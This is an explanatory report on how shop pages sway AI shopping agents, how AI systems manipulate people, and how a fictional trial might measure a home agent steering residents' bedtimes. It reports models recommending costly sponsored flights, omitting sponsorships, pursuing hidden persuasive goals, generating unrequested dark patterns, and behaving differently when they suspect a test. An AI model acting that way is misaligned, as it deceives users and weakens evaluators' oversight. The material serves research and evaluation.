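When an agent buys Nadia's coffee, it chooses from a page that a shop has arranged. The arrangement can influence the agent, whose choice then becomes Nadia's default. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on language models in simulated shops. Some researchers also recorded people's choices, and one study examined listings on a real marketplace. The models tested are older than the best ones on sale in December 2026, which may respond differently.

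### How a shop's page influences an agent

*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) tested leading language models on a decision task adapted from research on people. The task included defaults, suggestions, highlighted information and "optimal" nudges, which are calculated from a model of how people choose when thinking takes effort. The language models were far more responsive than people, so a cue that barely changed human choices could change theirs a lot, for better or worse. Asking them to reason step by step didn't reliably help. Some newer reasoning models came closer to human levels, but they did so inconsistently and used a lot of computing power.

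Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran similar tests in a simulated online shop. Their software, ABxLab, intercepts a web page before the agent reads it and changes a price, a rating or a line of text. The agent had two product pages open and had to put the better product in the basket. In some trials, the researchers added a line under one product's title saying that it was a best seller or a top pick of the review site Wirecutter. They ran more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, and 30 people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

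The table shows how much such a line raised the chance of a product being chosen, in percentage points, for some of the models.

| Who chose | Products with their original ratings and prices | Products with equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| People | 9.9 | Not tested |

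Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are much more susceptible than people, but this is less clear for nudges than for other features of the page. People were tested only with the original ratings and prices, and in that condition nine of the 17 models responded to nudges less than people did. The largest effects came when ratings and prices were equal, which left the agent little else to base its choice on. One of the nudges, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", was also a good reason to choose a product.

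Ratings affected agents much more than people: a higher rating raised GPT-5's chance of choosing a product by 62 percentage points, compared with 5 for people. Preferring the better-rated product is sensible when the user has stated no preferences, but small differences were almost enough to decide the agents' choices. Doubling the price affected those choices only modestly more than a small price gap did, so a seller might get many agents to choose its product by charging just slightly less.

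When the researchers told the agents that their user didn't trust expert recommendations, those recommendations had almost no effect. When they said the user valued them, the agents followed them almost every time and largely ignored price and rating. Nadia could therefore protect herself from one kind of nudge with a single sentence, but if she mentions a tight budget, her agent may buy the cheapest coffee however bad its reviews are.

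More reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents buy groceries for a meal with friends. The agents ran on six models and made 21,600 choices, each between two products in a category such as coffee beans. One version of the shop preselected one of the products. Another labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which product was preselected or labelled, so an agent that ignored this would choose that product half the time.

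With reasoning switched off, agents kept the preselected product 92% of the time. With high reasoning, this fell to 86%, but agents bought the product with the satisfaction label 98% of the time, up from 96%. Some models changed much more than average. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, which is about chance, down from 84%. GPT-5.4-mini bought the labelled product 99% of the time, up from 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 bought it every time, with or without reasoning.

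A likely explanation is that a preselected box gives no reason to want a product, so an agent that compares the two options can easily dismiss it. A satisfaction label looks like evidence, and an agent that thinks for longer may give it more weight. Following the label wasn't foolish, since the agents knew nothing about the friends' tastes, but they couldn't check it, and a dishonest shop could put it on any product.

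Neither shopping experiment followed the goods to a customer, so the effect on people has to be estimated. Suppose 1,000 people would divide evenly between two coffees, and the shop labels one of them. If people shopped for themselves and the label had the 9.9-point effect that nudges had on people in the ABxLab study, about 100 would switch to it. If agents shopped for them and 98% bought the labelled coffee, 490 of the 500 people who preferred the other one would get the wrong coffee. If a tenth of them returned it, 441 would still keep it. Agents that knew their users' tastes would make fewer of these mistakes.

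### Sellers' pages since ChatGPT

If agents respond to wording, sellers have a reason to write for them. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) looked for signs of this in more than six million listings on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. The paper defines a mecha-nudge as a change in how choices are presented that influences AI agents without making the page materially worse for people, whether or not the seller intended it.

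They measured how much a listing's text reveals about what an agent will do with it:

1. GPT-5-mini read each listing and decided whether to select it or pass.
2. The researchers trained one model to predict that decision from the text and another to predict it without the text.
3. For listings that the models had not trained on, they calculated

bits = log₂ p(decision, with the text) − log₂ p(decision, without the text)

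where p is the probability that a model gave to the decision GPT-5-mini actually made. The researchers balanced the sample so that half the decisions were selections. Without the text, p is therefore about 0.5, and the most that a text can typically add is 1 bit. If the text lets the model predict the decision with 80% confidence, it adds 0.68 bits.

Listings from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 averaged 0.645 bits out of a possible 1. Later listings averaged 0.143 bits more, about 40% of the possible increase. That is roughly like going from 78% to 86% confidence in the agent's decision.

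The rise means that agents' decisions became more predictable, not necessarily that agents bought more, since a listing can become easier to select or easier to reject. Words such as "scarce" and "junk" made GPT-5-mini's decision more predictable.

The timing fits the idea that sellers adapted to AI. The measure was flat before ChatGPT, jumped after its release and then declined over the following year. It rose again from late 2024, when ChatGPT Search began to read live listings. Frey and Ethayarajh also tested several other explanations:

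- **Sellers used AI to write their listings.** When the researchers had GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings, the measure rose by only 0.018 bits. A commercial detector classed fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written.
- **The products or sellers changed.** Adjusting for price, ratings, reviews and discounts reduced the rise to 0.117 bits.
- **Text in general changed.** Drug descriptions showed no rise, but they follow strict templates, so they are a weak comparison for a marketplace.
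- **Listings became clearer for everyone.** In a survey, newer listings contained 0.015 fewer bits of information about people's own decisions, a difference that could be due to chance.

There are other possible explanations. The data come from a November 2025 snapshot, so every listing from before ChatGPT had survived for about three years, and survivors may differ from ordinary listings. That would more likely produce a gradual change than a sudden jump, though. Etsy has also added AI features for sellers, which could have changed how they write even if they weren't thinking about agents.

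Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* reports that sellers were already discussing on forums how to optimise for automation, so some of the adaptation was probably deliberate. Other sellers may have copied successful listings. Among newer listings, an extra bit was associated with 82% more customer reviews, a rough sign of sales, but this fell to 15.5% after adjusting for the seller and the listing's age. Both figures are correlations, so they don't show that the wording increased sales.

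### Sponsored products

A seller can also pay the company that runs the agent. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Background instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much.

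Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight, and the researchers checked what models said if they brought up a sponsored alternative. No model made false statements about either flight, and most of the newer models rarely left out the price. But Claude 4.5 Opus failed to mention the sponsorship at least 95% of the time, although it had been among the least likely to recommend the expensive flight. Such omissions could break American rules on deceptive advertising. An agent that buys without a conversation would have even fewer chances to mention a sponsor.

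Putting sponsored products first seems to have only a small effect when people make the final choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book to keep. They randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick one 20% of the time.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
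|---|---|---|
| Search engine placed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot actively persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |

The last column shows the average share of the books people named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. The difference between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. Most of the influence in this experiment came from words, which is a good reason not to assume that silent influence is always stronger. But participants could swipe past the sponsored books and choose another, which people can't do when an agent completes the purchase for them.

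An assistant can also favour a product through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this with simulated shoppers. Suppose a sponsored coffee is unusually strong but expensive. The assistant asks Nadia how strong she likes her coffee but never asks about price, which matters more to her. She answers truthfully, and a separate ranking system with no information about the sponsor picks the strong coffee. An inspector who checked only the ranking would find that it matched her answer. The simulation shows that this is possible, but it doesn't measure how much real shoppers would lose.

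Users have a simple defence in conversation, which is to ask for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. A prompt of about thirty tokens (a sentence or two) asking for a table removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except when the sponsored product was harmful. A general appeal to the user's interests worked less well in Wu and colleagues' tests. When they told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only for the customer, both models often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. But a table helps only if somebody reads it, and Nadia handed over her coffee orders so that she wouldn't have to compare brands.

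### Less variety

An agent can narrow what someone buys even if no seller is trying to influence the agent. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual people's choices were compared with other people's, and how varied each person's own choices were.

In the experiment, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films, books or podcasts from a catalogue of 150. Two agents then chose the same number of items for each person. The generic agent had no information about the person, while the personalised one had a 20-line profile based on the person's ChatGPT history. The effect sizes below compare each agent's choices with the person's own.

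| | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the choices were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Variety of genres | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Variety by a measure of how alike the items were | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose far more popular items than people did, though from a wider range. The personalised agent chose more unusual items than people did, but they were more alike. In an earlier study by the same researchers, GPT-4o chose between pairs of pages that each of 1,000 Facebook users already followed. Both the generic agent (effect size 0.21) and the personalised agent (0.08) favoured popular pages. The evidence that agents make people's choices less distinctive is therefore strong for generic agents but mixed for personalised ones.

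The researchers also showed people the catalogue in either a random order or one chosen by an AI system. The order made almost no difference to how unusual or varied their choices were. Like the e-book experiment, this suggests that order doesn't sway people much when they still choose for themselves, at least if they can see all the options.

Agents narrowed choices more when they picked one item at a time instead of a whole set, and when they used the person's past choices of the same kind. Nadia's grocery agent would probably do both, since it reorders coffee when she runs out and can use her old orders. But agents that used past choices were also better at giving unusual selections to people with unusual tastes.

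The study measured what agents chose but didn't follow people living with those choices, so it can't show whether a person's tastes would narrow after a year. Less variety may be what someone wants from a coffee order, but it is a more serious loss in films or books, where people often find out what they like by trying something different.

### Dark patterns that nobody requested

Agents also build pages for people to use. For example, an agent can make a custom dashboard for a Google home, and many small businesses could have an agent build their online shop. These pages can contain dark patterns even if the person who requested the page didn't ask for any.

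In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) had 20 people use ChatGPT to create pages for an online shop. The participants asked for designs that would increase purchases or newsletter sign-ups, but did not ask for deceptive ones. Every page contained at least one dark pattern, and ChatGPT gave no warning. Only four participants expressed concern about the designs.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deception at Scale*, followed this up with a larger study, presented in April 2026. They had four models generate 1,080 parts of shop pages, such as shopping baskets and membership forms, and at least three designers checked each one. Overall, 55.8% contained at least one dark pattern. The rate depended on the instructions:

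| Instructions to the model | Parts with a dark pattern |
|---|---|
| No one's interests mentioned | 52.5% |
| Business goals, such as more sales and more time on the site | 68.3% |
| Usability goals, such as clear feedback and efficient tasks | 46.7% |

The increase with business goals was statistically reliable, but the decrease with usability goals was not. In a smaller follow-up, instructions based on human values such as privacy and autonomy reduced the rate most, from 54.2% to 38.9%, though this could also be due to chance.

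These rates depend heavily on what counts as a dark pattern. About a fifth of the instances involved colour, such as a bright red button meant to create urgency, which many people would consider ordinary advertising. Another tenth involved missing information, such as a sign-up form without a privacy policy, which a complete website might provide elsewhere. Other cases are hard to defend, such as membership cancellation pages that offered only a "Pause Membership" button and baskets that had no way to remove an item.

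Neither study tested home dashboards, where there is less to sell. But if an operator told an agent to maximise use of a dashboard, the agent could plausibly make its own suggestions large and bright and leave the override button small and grey. Nadia might not object, since most of Krauß and colleagues' participants were satisfied with the pages they had requested.

### From the seller's page to Nadia's kitchen

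All these kinds of influence can affect a single purchase, such as Nadia's bag of coffee. Different people could see each one, but no one is well placed to see them all.

| Step | How influence could enter | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| The seller writes the listing | Wording that affects agents | Anyone can read the words, but only tests on agents reveal their effect |
| The shop arranges the page | A preselected bag, a satisfaction label or the order of products | The shop, and the agent's operator if it saves the page |
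| The operator instructs the agent | A preference for sponsors | The operator, and perhaps the sponsor |
| The agent asks what Nadia wants | A question about strength but not price | Nadia sees the question, but not the ones it left out |
| The agent chooses | A tendency to pick popular, familiar or labelled products | Someone who can repeat the choice under different conditions |
| The coffee arrives | Keeping it takes no effort, while returning it does | Nadia sees one bag and none of the alternatives |

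An investigator could separate some of these influences by rerunning the purchase and changing one thing at a time, as ABxLab does. Suppose the agent buys the labelled coffee in 95 of 100 runs, but in only 50 when the investigator removes the label. The label accounts for 45 of those purchases. The investigator could then restore the label and remove the operator's preference for sponsors instead. If that also reduces the number to 50, the effects of the label and the sponsorship depend on each other, and it makes little sense to divide the blame between them.

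This test requires the page exactly as the agent saw it, the operator's instructions, Nadia's stored profile and the same version of the model. Shops change their pages often, and her receipt records only the brand and the price. The purchase also goes into her order history. If the agent consults that history next month, it may buy the same coffee again after the label is gone, and a test on the new page would not show why.

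## Google DeepMind's manipulation tests and what conversation leaves out

Researchers could find out what had influenced a shopping agent by changing one line of a page and running the purchase again, but developers mostly use conversations to test whether a model manipulates people. In this section's experiments, real people talked to or worked with recent AI systems, and none of those systems controlled anyone's surroundings.

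### Nine experiments in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people. They covered public policy, finance and health, with one experiment per topic in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they rated a policy such as police use of live facial recognition, divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

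- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the person against the policy, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **Flip cards:** there was no AI, and participants read six short cards that favoured one side.

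After at least five exchanges with the model, or after the cards, participants gave their view again. They could then act on it by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser, or giving up or staking part of their bonus. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers debriefed everyone.

The study measures propensity and efficacy separately. Propensity is how often a system tries to influence people in a given way, and efficacy is how much people change as a result. For propensity, the researchers calculated

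propensity = responses with at least one manipulative cue ÷ all responses

The researchers counted eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, casting doubt on the people and institutions around a person, and casting doubt on the person's own perception. They used a second language model to detect these cues, but only in the conversations about policy, where they had checked its accuracy.

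One measure of efficacy was how many people switched sides. The table covers people whose first answer opposed the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In finance, conversation changed far more minds than cards did, and in policy it changed somewhat more. In health, only explicit steering beat the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews by other users. Participants also found the model repetitive on health.

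People's actions changed less than their views. In finance, 62% of people in the explicit condition and 60% in the non-explicit one staked some of their bonus, compared with 52% of those who read cards. In policy, about 15% of people in each AI condition offered a donation, compared with 12% of those who read cards. The difference in donations could be due to chance.

### Whether more cues meant more influence

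In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a cue under explicit steering, compared with 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But people changed their minds only slightly more often under explicit steering, 49% against 46%. The margin of error on that gap is about 6 percentage points either way, so the extra cues may have had no effect or a modest one.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more manipulative cues doesn't necessarily make manipulation more successful. That conclusion is fair, but it rests on one subject area. Explicit steering worked better than non-explicit steering at changing minds in health and at strengthening existing preferences in finance. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, so we can't tell whether cues explain the difference.

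People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations. A model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

An earlier experiment also suggests that the hidden goal matters more than the tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues had 233 people discuss imaginary decisions with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden goal of promoting a bad option, or one with the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a fight with a friend, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden goal and 41.5%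 with the added tactics. In financial decisions, the rate was about 60% with either manipulative chatbot, while the paper gives two different figures for the neutral one, 28.3% and 35.8%.

Most participants still called the manipulative chatbots helpful, including 87% of those who discussed financial decisions with the hidden-goal version. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the experiment, published in the journal *PNAS* in September 2026, found shifts of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones.

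A developer could therefore train a model to stop using guilt and false urgency, report a large fall in propensity, and leave its influence on people almost unchanged.

### Open argument and hidden argument

Models can also be very persuasive without hiding anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In a test with real money, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for talking to a canvasser.

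The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Most of the effect also wore off, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

Hidden argument did much worse in a field experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One version quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted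 opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is good evidence against assuming that influence is strong because it is hidden. Velez and colleagues think survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. That limit is weaker for an agent in a home. The chatbot could argue its case only when the conversation turned to economics, but an agent could dim Nadia's lamps every evening. Dimming also doesn't require winning an argument, so the experiment can't show whether eight weeks of dimming would have as little effect as eight weeks of hidden argument.

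### An action has no wording to score

Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as a kind of persuasion and treat nudging as separate. Their test covers only text, so it would not detect an AI agent that kept thousands of people up late by dimming their lamps.

An investigator could try to extend the list of cues to actions, but a log entry reading "living room, 30%, 9:40 pm" contains nothing like a false promise. Even text is hard to score. The language model that looked for cues was correct on 94.8% of clear examples but matched human judgements on only 57.3% of difficult ones. Experts agreed with the model only slightly more often than chance would predict, and they agreed with laypeople no more often than chance. Actions would presumably be harder to judge, since the same log entry could come from an agent saving electricity or one trying to keep Nadia on the sofa.

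Many agents write out some reasoning before they act, and an investigator could check it for a motive. That might catch an agent whose operator told it to increase viewing. It would help less if the agent had picked up the habit in training, because the agent might then write only "evening routine".

Some safeguards have the same gap. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the screen labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording and explained the chatbot's possible goal. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. Nadia's agent could notify her whenever it dims the lamps, but the notice wouldn't explain why it dimmed them.

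### Small effects over many evenings

The DeepMind experiments compare a person's view before and after a single session. A home agent's influence could be too small to detect in one evening but still matter over several months.

Suppose dimming the lamps delays Nadia's bedtime by an average of 10 minutes, while her bedtime varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 45 minutes for other reasons. With n evenings of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

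45 × √(2/n)

Researchers usually want an effect to be about twice its standard error, which here requires a standard error of 5 minutes and n = 162. That is 324 evenings in total, or more than ten months. Studying many homes at once would take less time, but it would give an average that might not apply to her.

The effect could also change over time. The influence of one conversation fades, but an agent can dim the lamps again the next day. Nadia might get used to dim light, as people seem to get used to walking prompts, or she might settle into a later routine that continues after the agent stops. A one-session test can't distinguish between these outcomes.

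### Habits that change without beliefs

If a researcher asked Nadia in March when she should go to bed, she might say eleven, just as she did in October. A belief scale would show no change even if she now went to bed at midnight.

In the conversation experiments too, changes in behaviour did not always match changes in belief. In the DeepMind study, Indian participants were more likely than the others to commit to an action in health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave some of them a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant about inflation and their household budgets. The assistant generally recommended cutting back. Its advice changed how people's expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but their uncertainty and explanations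 of inflation stayed largely the same.

The DeepMind study's behavioural tasks are closer than its belief scales to what a home test needs. But each task was a single decision, made minutes after the conversation by a participant who knew they were making it. Nadia may stay where she is until midnight without ever deciding to.

### Innocent reasons

A false deadline is wrong regardless of what else the chatbot has written. Few household actions are wrong on their own, so an evaluator who checked each action in Nadia's evening separately could approve them all.

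The pattern over many evenings may be more revealing. Suppose the agent dims the lamps on 27 of 30 evenings when a new episode is waiting and on 6 of 30 when there isn't one. Saving electricity is then a poor explanation, because electricity costs the same on both kinds of evening. There could still be an innocent reason, since Nadia may like to watch television in the dark. To rule that out, an investigator would have to ask her or know what she preferred before the agent arrived.

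Evaluators could also make the opposite mistake and flag every action that happens to benefit the operator. That would include a lot of ordinary help, since companies tend to earn more from agents that people like using.

### What still works for an agent that acts

The split between propensity and efficacy survives, though propensity needs a new definition. Instead of counting cues, a researcher could count how much more often the agent takes an action than a reference policy would. If the effect of each action is roughly constant,

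average effect per evening = (agent's rate − reference rate) × effect of one action

Suppose the agent dims the lamps on 60% of evenings and the reference policy does so on 20%. If Nadia loses 10 minutes of sleep each time, the extra dimming means she loses an average of 0.4 × 10 = 4 minutes a night. A second agent never touches the lamps, but on 5% of evenings it does something the reference policy would never do, and she loses an hour of sleep. Her average loss is 3 minutes a night, nearly as much, yet a test that only counted actions would make the second agent look eight times safer. The formula underestimates the loss if an agent has learned to act on the evenings when Nadia is easiest to sway.

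Random assignment also still works, and it can detect influence without anyone having to score cues. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 experts in data analysis an AI agent to work with. For each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

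That agent used words, but the same reasoning applies to agents that don't. If a coin flip decides which option an agent favours, and people's choices shift to match, the agent has influenced them, no matter how reasonable each step looked or what they say afterwards. That influence isn't necessarily manipulation, and the experts may have had good reason to listen to the agent.

The measured effect depends as much on the comparison condition as on the agent. DeepMind's flip cards were one-sided, so the study measured how much more a conversation influences people than slanted reading does. If the health cards had been duller, the model would have looked more dangerous without behaving any differently. A home test has the same weakness if its reference policy already influences people strongly, for example by leaving autoplay on. Results also transfer badly between settings. None of DeepMind's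 three subject areas was a good guide to the others, and 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries showed a reliable difference. An agent that is harmless when it controls lamps in Ohio may therefore not be harmless when it orders groceries in Delhi.

The model had a hidden goal in both AI conditions of the human experiments, so even the 8.8% doesn't show how often it would use manipulative cues if nobody had asked it to change anyone's mind. The researchers came closest to testing this in a separate set of conversations with simulated people, where a model that was only supposed to help them decide used such cues in 1.9% of its responses. The condition without a hidden goal matters most for studying steering that a home agent has picked up in training, and a test would have to compare the ordinary agent with a reference policy over weeks in real homes.

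Testing with simulated residents would be cheaper, but the results may be wrong. In the two conditions with a hidden goal, the model used cues more than twice as often with simulated people as with real ones (64.5% against 30.3% in one condition and 22.3% against 8.8% in the other).

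## How to measure what a home agent does to the people in it

Simulated people are a poor guide to how real people respond, but researchers can still use them to check what an agent does. A full test of a home agent could therefore start in a simulated home and finish in real ones. Nobody appears to have run such a test. The trial described here is a proposal that combines existing methods, mostly from medicine, online experiments and AI safety research. The company, homes and results in it are fictional.

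Suppose the agent in Nadia's flat runs her lights, heating and television, and its operator earns more when customers watch more. The agent could keep her on the sofa by dimming the lamps, starting the next episode, or warming the living room while the bedroom stays cold. Researchers would need to find out whether this incentive changes what the agent does, whether the agent changes what people do, and whether those people would have chosen the change.

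### Step 1: run the agent with and without the incentive

Researchers would run the agent twice on the same simulated evenings, with background instructions that differ in one sentence. In one version the company charges a flat monthly fee, and in the other it earns more when residents watch more. A consistent difference in the agent's actions would then come from that sentence.

*SimuHome* would suit this step because its code is public and it is deterministic, so the same starting state and actions always produce the same result. It simulates light as well as temperature, and its 17 device types follow Matter, a standard that real household devices use. The simulator behind *SMH-Bench* handles bigger homes, but its code was not yet public when the benchmark was published.

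Both simulators would need residents. *AgentSense* (2025) describes using language models to invent a person, write her daily routine and break it into actions that a simulated home can run, but only for someone who lives alone. *Simulating the Resident* (2026) proposes a similar method for whole households, with schedules that can also operate real devices in a laboratory. A schedule written in advance doesn't change when the lamps dim. This limitation matters less in this step, which measures only the agent's choices, but the residents would still have to react plausibly enough for the agent to behave normally.

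Suppose the agent dims the lamps while an episode is waiting on 600 of 3,000 evenings without the incentive, and on 1,000 of 3,000 with it. The odds of dimming are 600 to 2,400 in the first case and 1,000 to 2,000 in the second, so

odds ratio = (1,000 / 2,000) ÷ (600 / 2,400) = 2

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues used odds ratios in a similar test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They independently varied 12 features of 11 test scenarios and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

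They also warn about circular analysis. Suppose the agent never dims the lamps at first, and the researchers adjust the simulated home until it does so with the incentive on. Dimming will probably fall when they remove the incentive, even if the incentive had no effect, because they picked a set-up in which the agent happened to dim a lot. To reduce this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on a random mix of conditions. The home test could do the same, and could also include a sentence about an irrelevant incentive, such as a commission on vacuum-cleaner bags. If that sentence increases dimming just as much, the agent is reacting to any mention of money.

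How strongly the operator's instructions are worded also matters. In the simulated shops of *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, a mild commercial instruction had no effect on the questions an assistant asked, but an explicit one did. Researchers should therefore use the operator's real instructions if they can get them, and otherwise test several versions.

Some of the simulated evenings should set the company's interest against Nadia's, for example when she has to get up at six. *CAVEAT* creates such a conflict by never letting the shop favour the product that is best for the user. A conflict makes steering easier to detect, but the result applies only to situations with one, so researchers would have to estimate separately how often those occur.

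The closest existing audit concerns travel booking. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) presented simulated travellers with the same holiday package twice, once with a message from a model that knew about commissions and once with a plain factual description. The model's message led to 7.7 more acceptances per 100 pairs when one language model played the traveller, and 3.5 more when another did. These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary bookings, because Liu used borderline packages that the travellers could easily have accepted or refused. The messages also differed in style, not just incentive. But the audit includes a useful check for faulty messages, such as refusals and leaked internal codes, which researchers might otherwise mistake for steering.

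Comparing two sets of instructions can entirely miss influence that the agent learned in training. An agent that learned to keep people watching may do so regardless of its instructions about money. Both runs would then show the same amount of dimming, and the odds ratio would be 1. A developer could look for this by training one copy of the agent with viewing time in its reward and one without. Outsiders usually can't do that, but they can compare both runs with a reference policy and look for an explanation of any extra dimming.

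### If the agent recognises the simulation

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would in a real home. The evidence comes from current language models, though not from home agents. In *SayDo* (2026), models controlled a simulated robot. The following figures cover episodes with a hazardous task and visible reasoning. Models appeared to suspect a test in 6% of episodes when they controlled the robot step by step, and in 19% when they gave only a single response. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it appeared to suspect a test and in 39% of the others.

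This is a correlation, and suspicion didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then went ahead with the hazardous task because it thought the test called for it. At a rate of 6%, suspicion would hardly change the average, but it would matter much more if an agent suspected a test on most evenings.

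A model's written reasoning also doesn't show everything the model has detected. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple detectors trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from real ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the best detector for each model would pick out the test more than 70% of the time. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about being in a test that its written reasoning leaves out, though the detectors don't show that the model acts on that information.

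Realistic test material may help. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute summarised tasks that their colleagues had given a coding agent in real work, then ran them in the test environment. They checked whether models could tell the two settings apart by looking for unprompted remarks and by asking the models directly. For a home agent, researchers could record a few weeks of device data from consenting households, replay the evenings in a simulator, and later compare how often the agent dims the lamps there and in real homes. If it dims them on 10% of simulated evenings and 30% of similar real ones, researchers shouldn't rely on the simulation, whether the agent recognised the test or the simulator was unrealistic.

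### Step 2: compare agent days with reference days

In real homes, the unit is a household-day, which should run from noon to noon so that a bedtime after midnight counts towards the evening before. Each household takes part for 30 days. The agent runs the home on 15 of them, chosen at random by software, and a reference policy runs it on the other 15. As in a micro-randomised trial, each home is mostly compared with itself.

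The main outcome should be bedtime, because it matters to residents and the company has no direct interest in it. A company could easily run this trial with viewing time alone, but an extra hour of television could mean either that Nadia found something she loves or that she was too comfortable to move. Liu makes the same criticism of tests that count bookings, since a holiday that suits the traveller and one that only pays a higher commission both count as a success.

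Researchers need to measure bedtime and minutes watched with sensors that the agent doesn't control. If they defined bedtime as the moment the lamps go off, the agent could change the recorded bedtime by turning off a lamp. A wristband or a sensor under the mattress would avoid this. Minutes watched should count only when somebody is in the room. Otherwise, an episode that starts automatically after Nadia has gone to bed would count as viewing.

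For each home, the estimate is

effect in one home = average bedtime on agent days − average bedtime on reference days

and for the trial as a whole

average effect = (effect in home 1 + effect in home 2 + … + effect in home H) / H

where H is the number of homes. Suppose Nadia goes to bed at 11:50 pm on average on agent days and 11:38 on reference days, a difference of 12 minutes. If two other homes have differences of −4 and 7 minutes, the average over the three is 5 minutes. Nadia's own figure means little, because with 15 days of each kind and bedtimes that vary by 45 minutes from night to night, its standard error is about 16 minutes.

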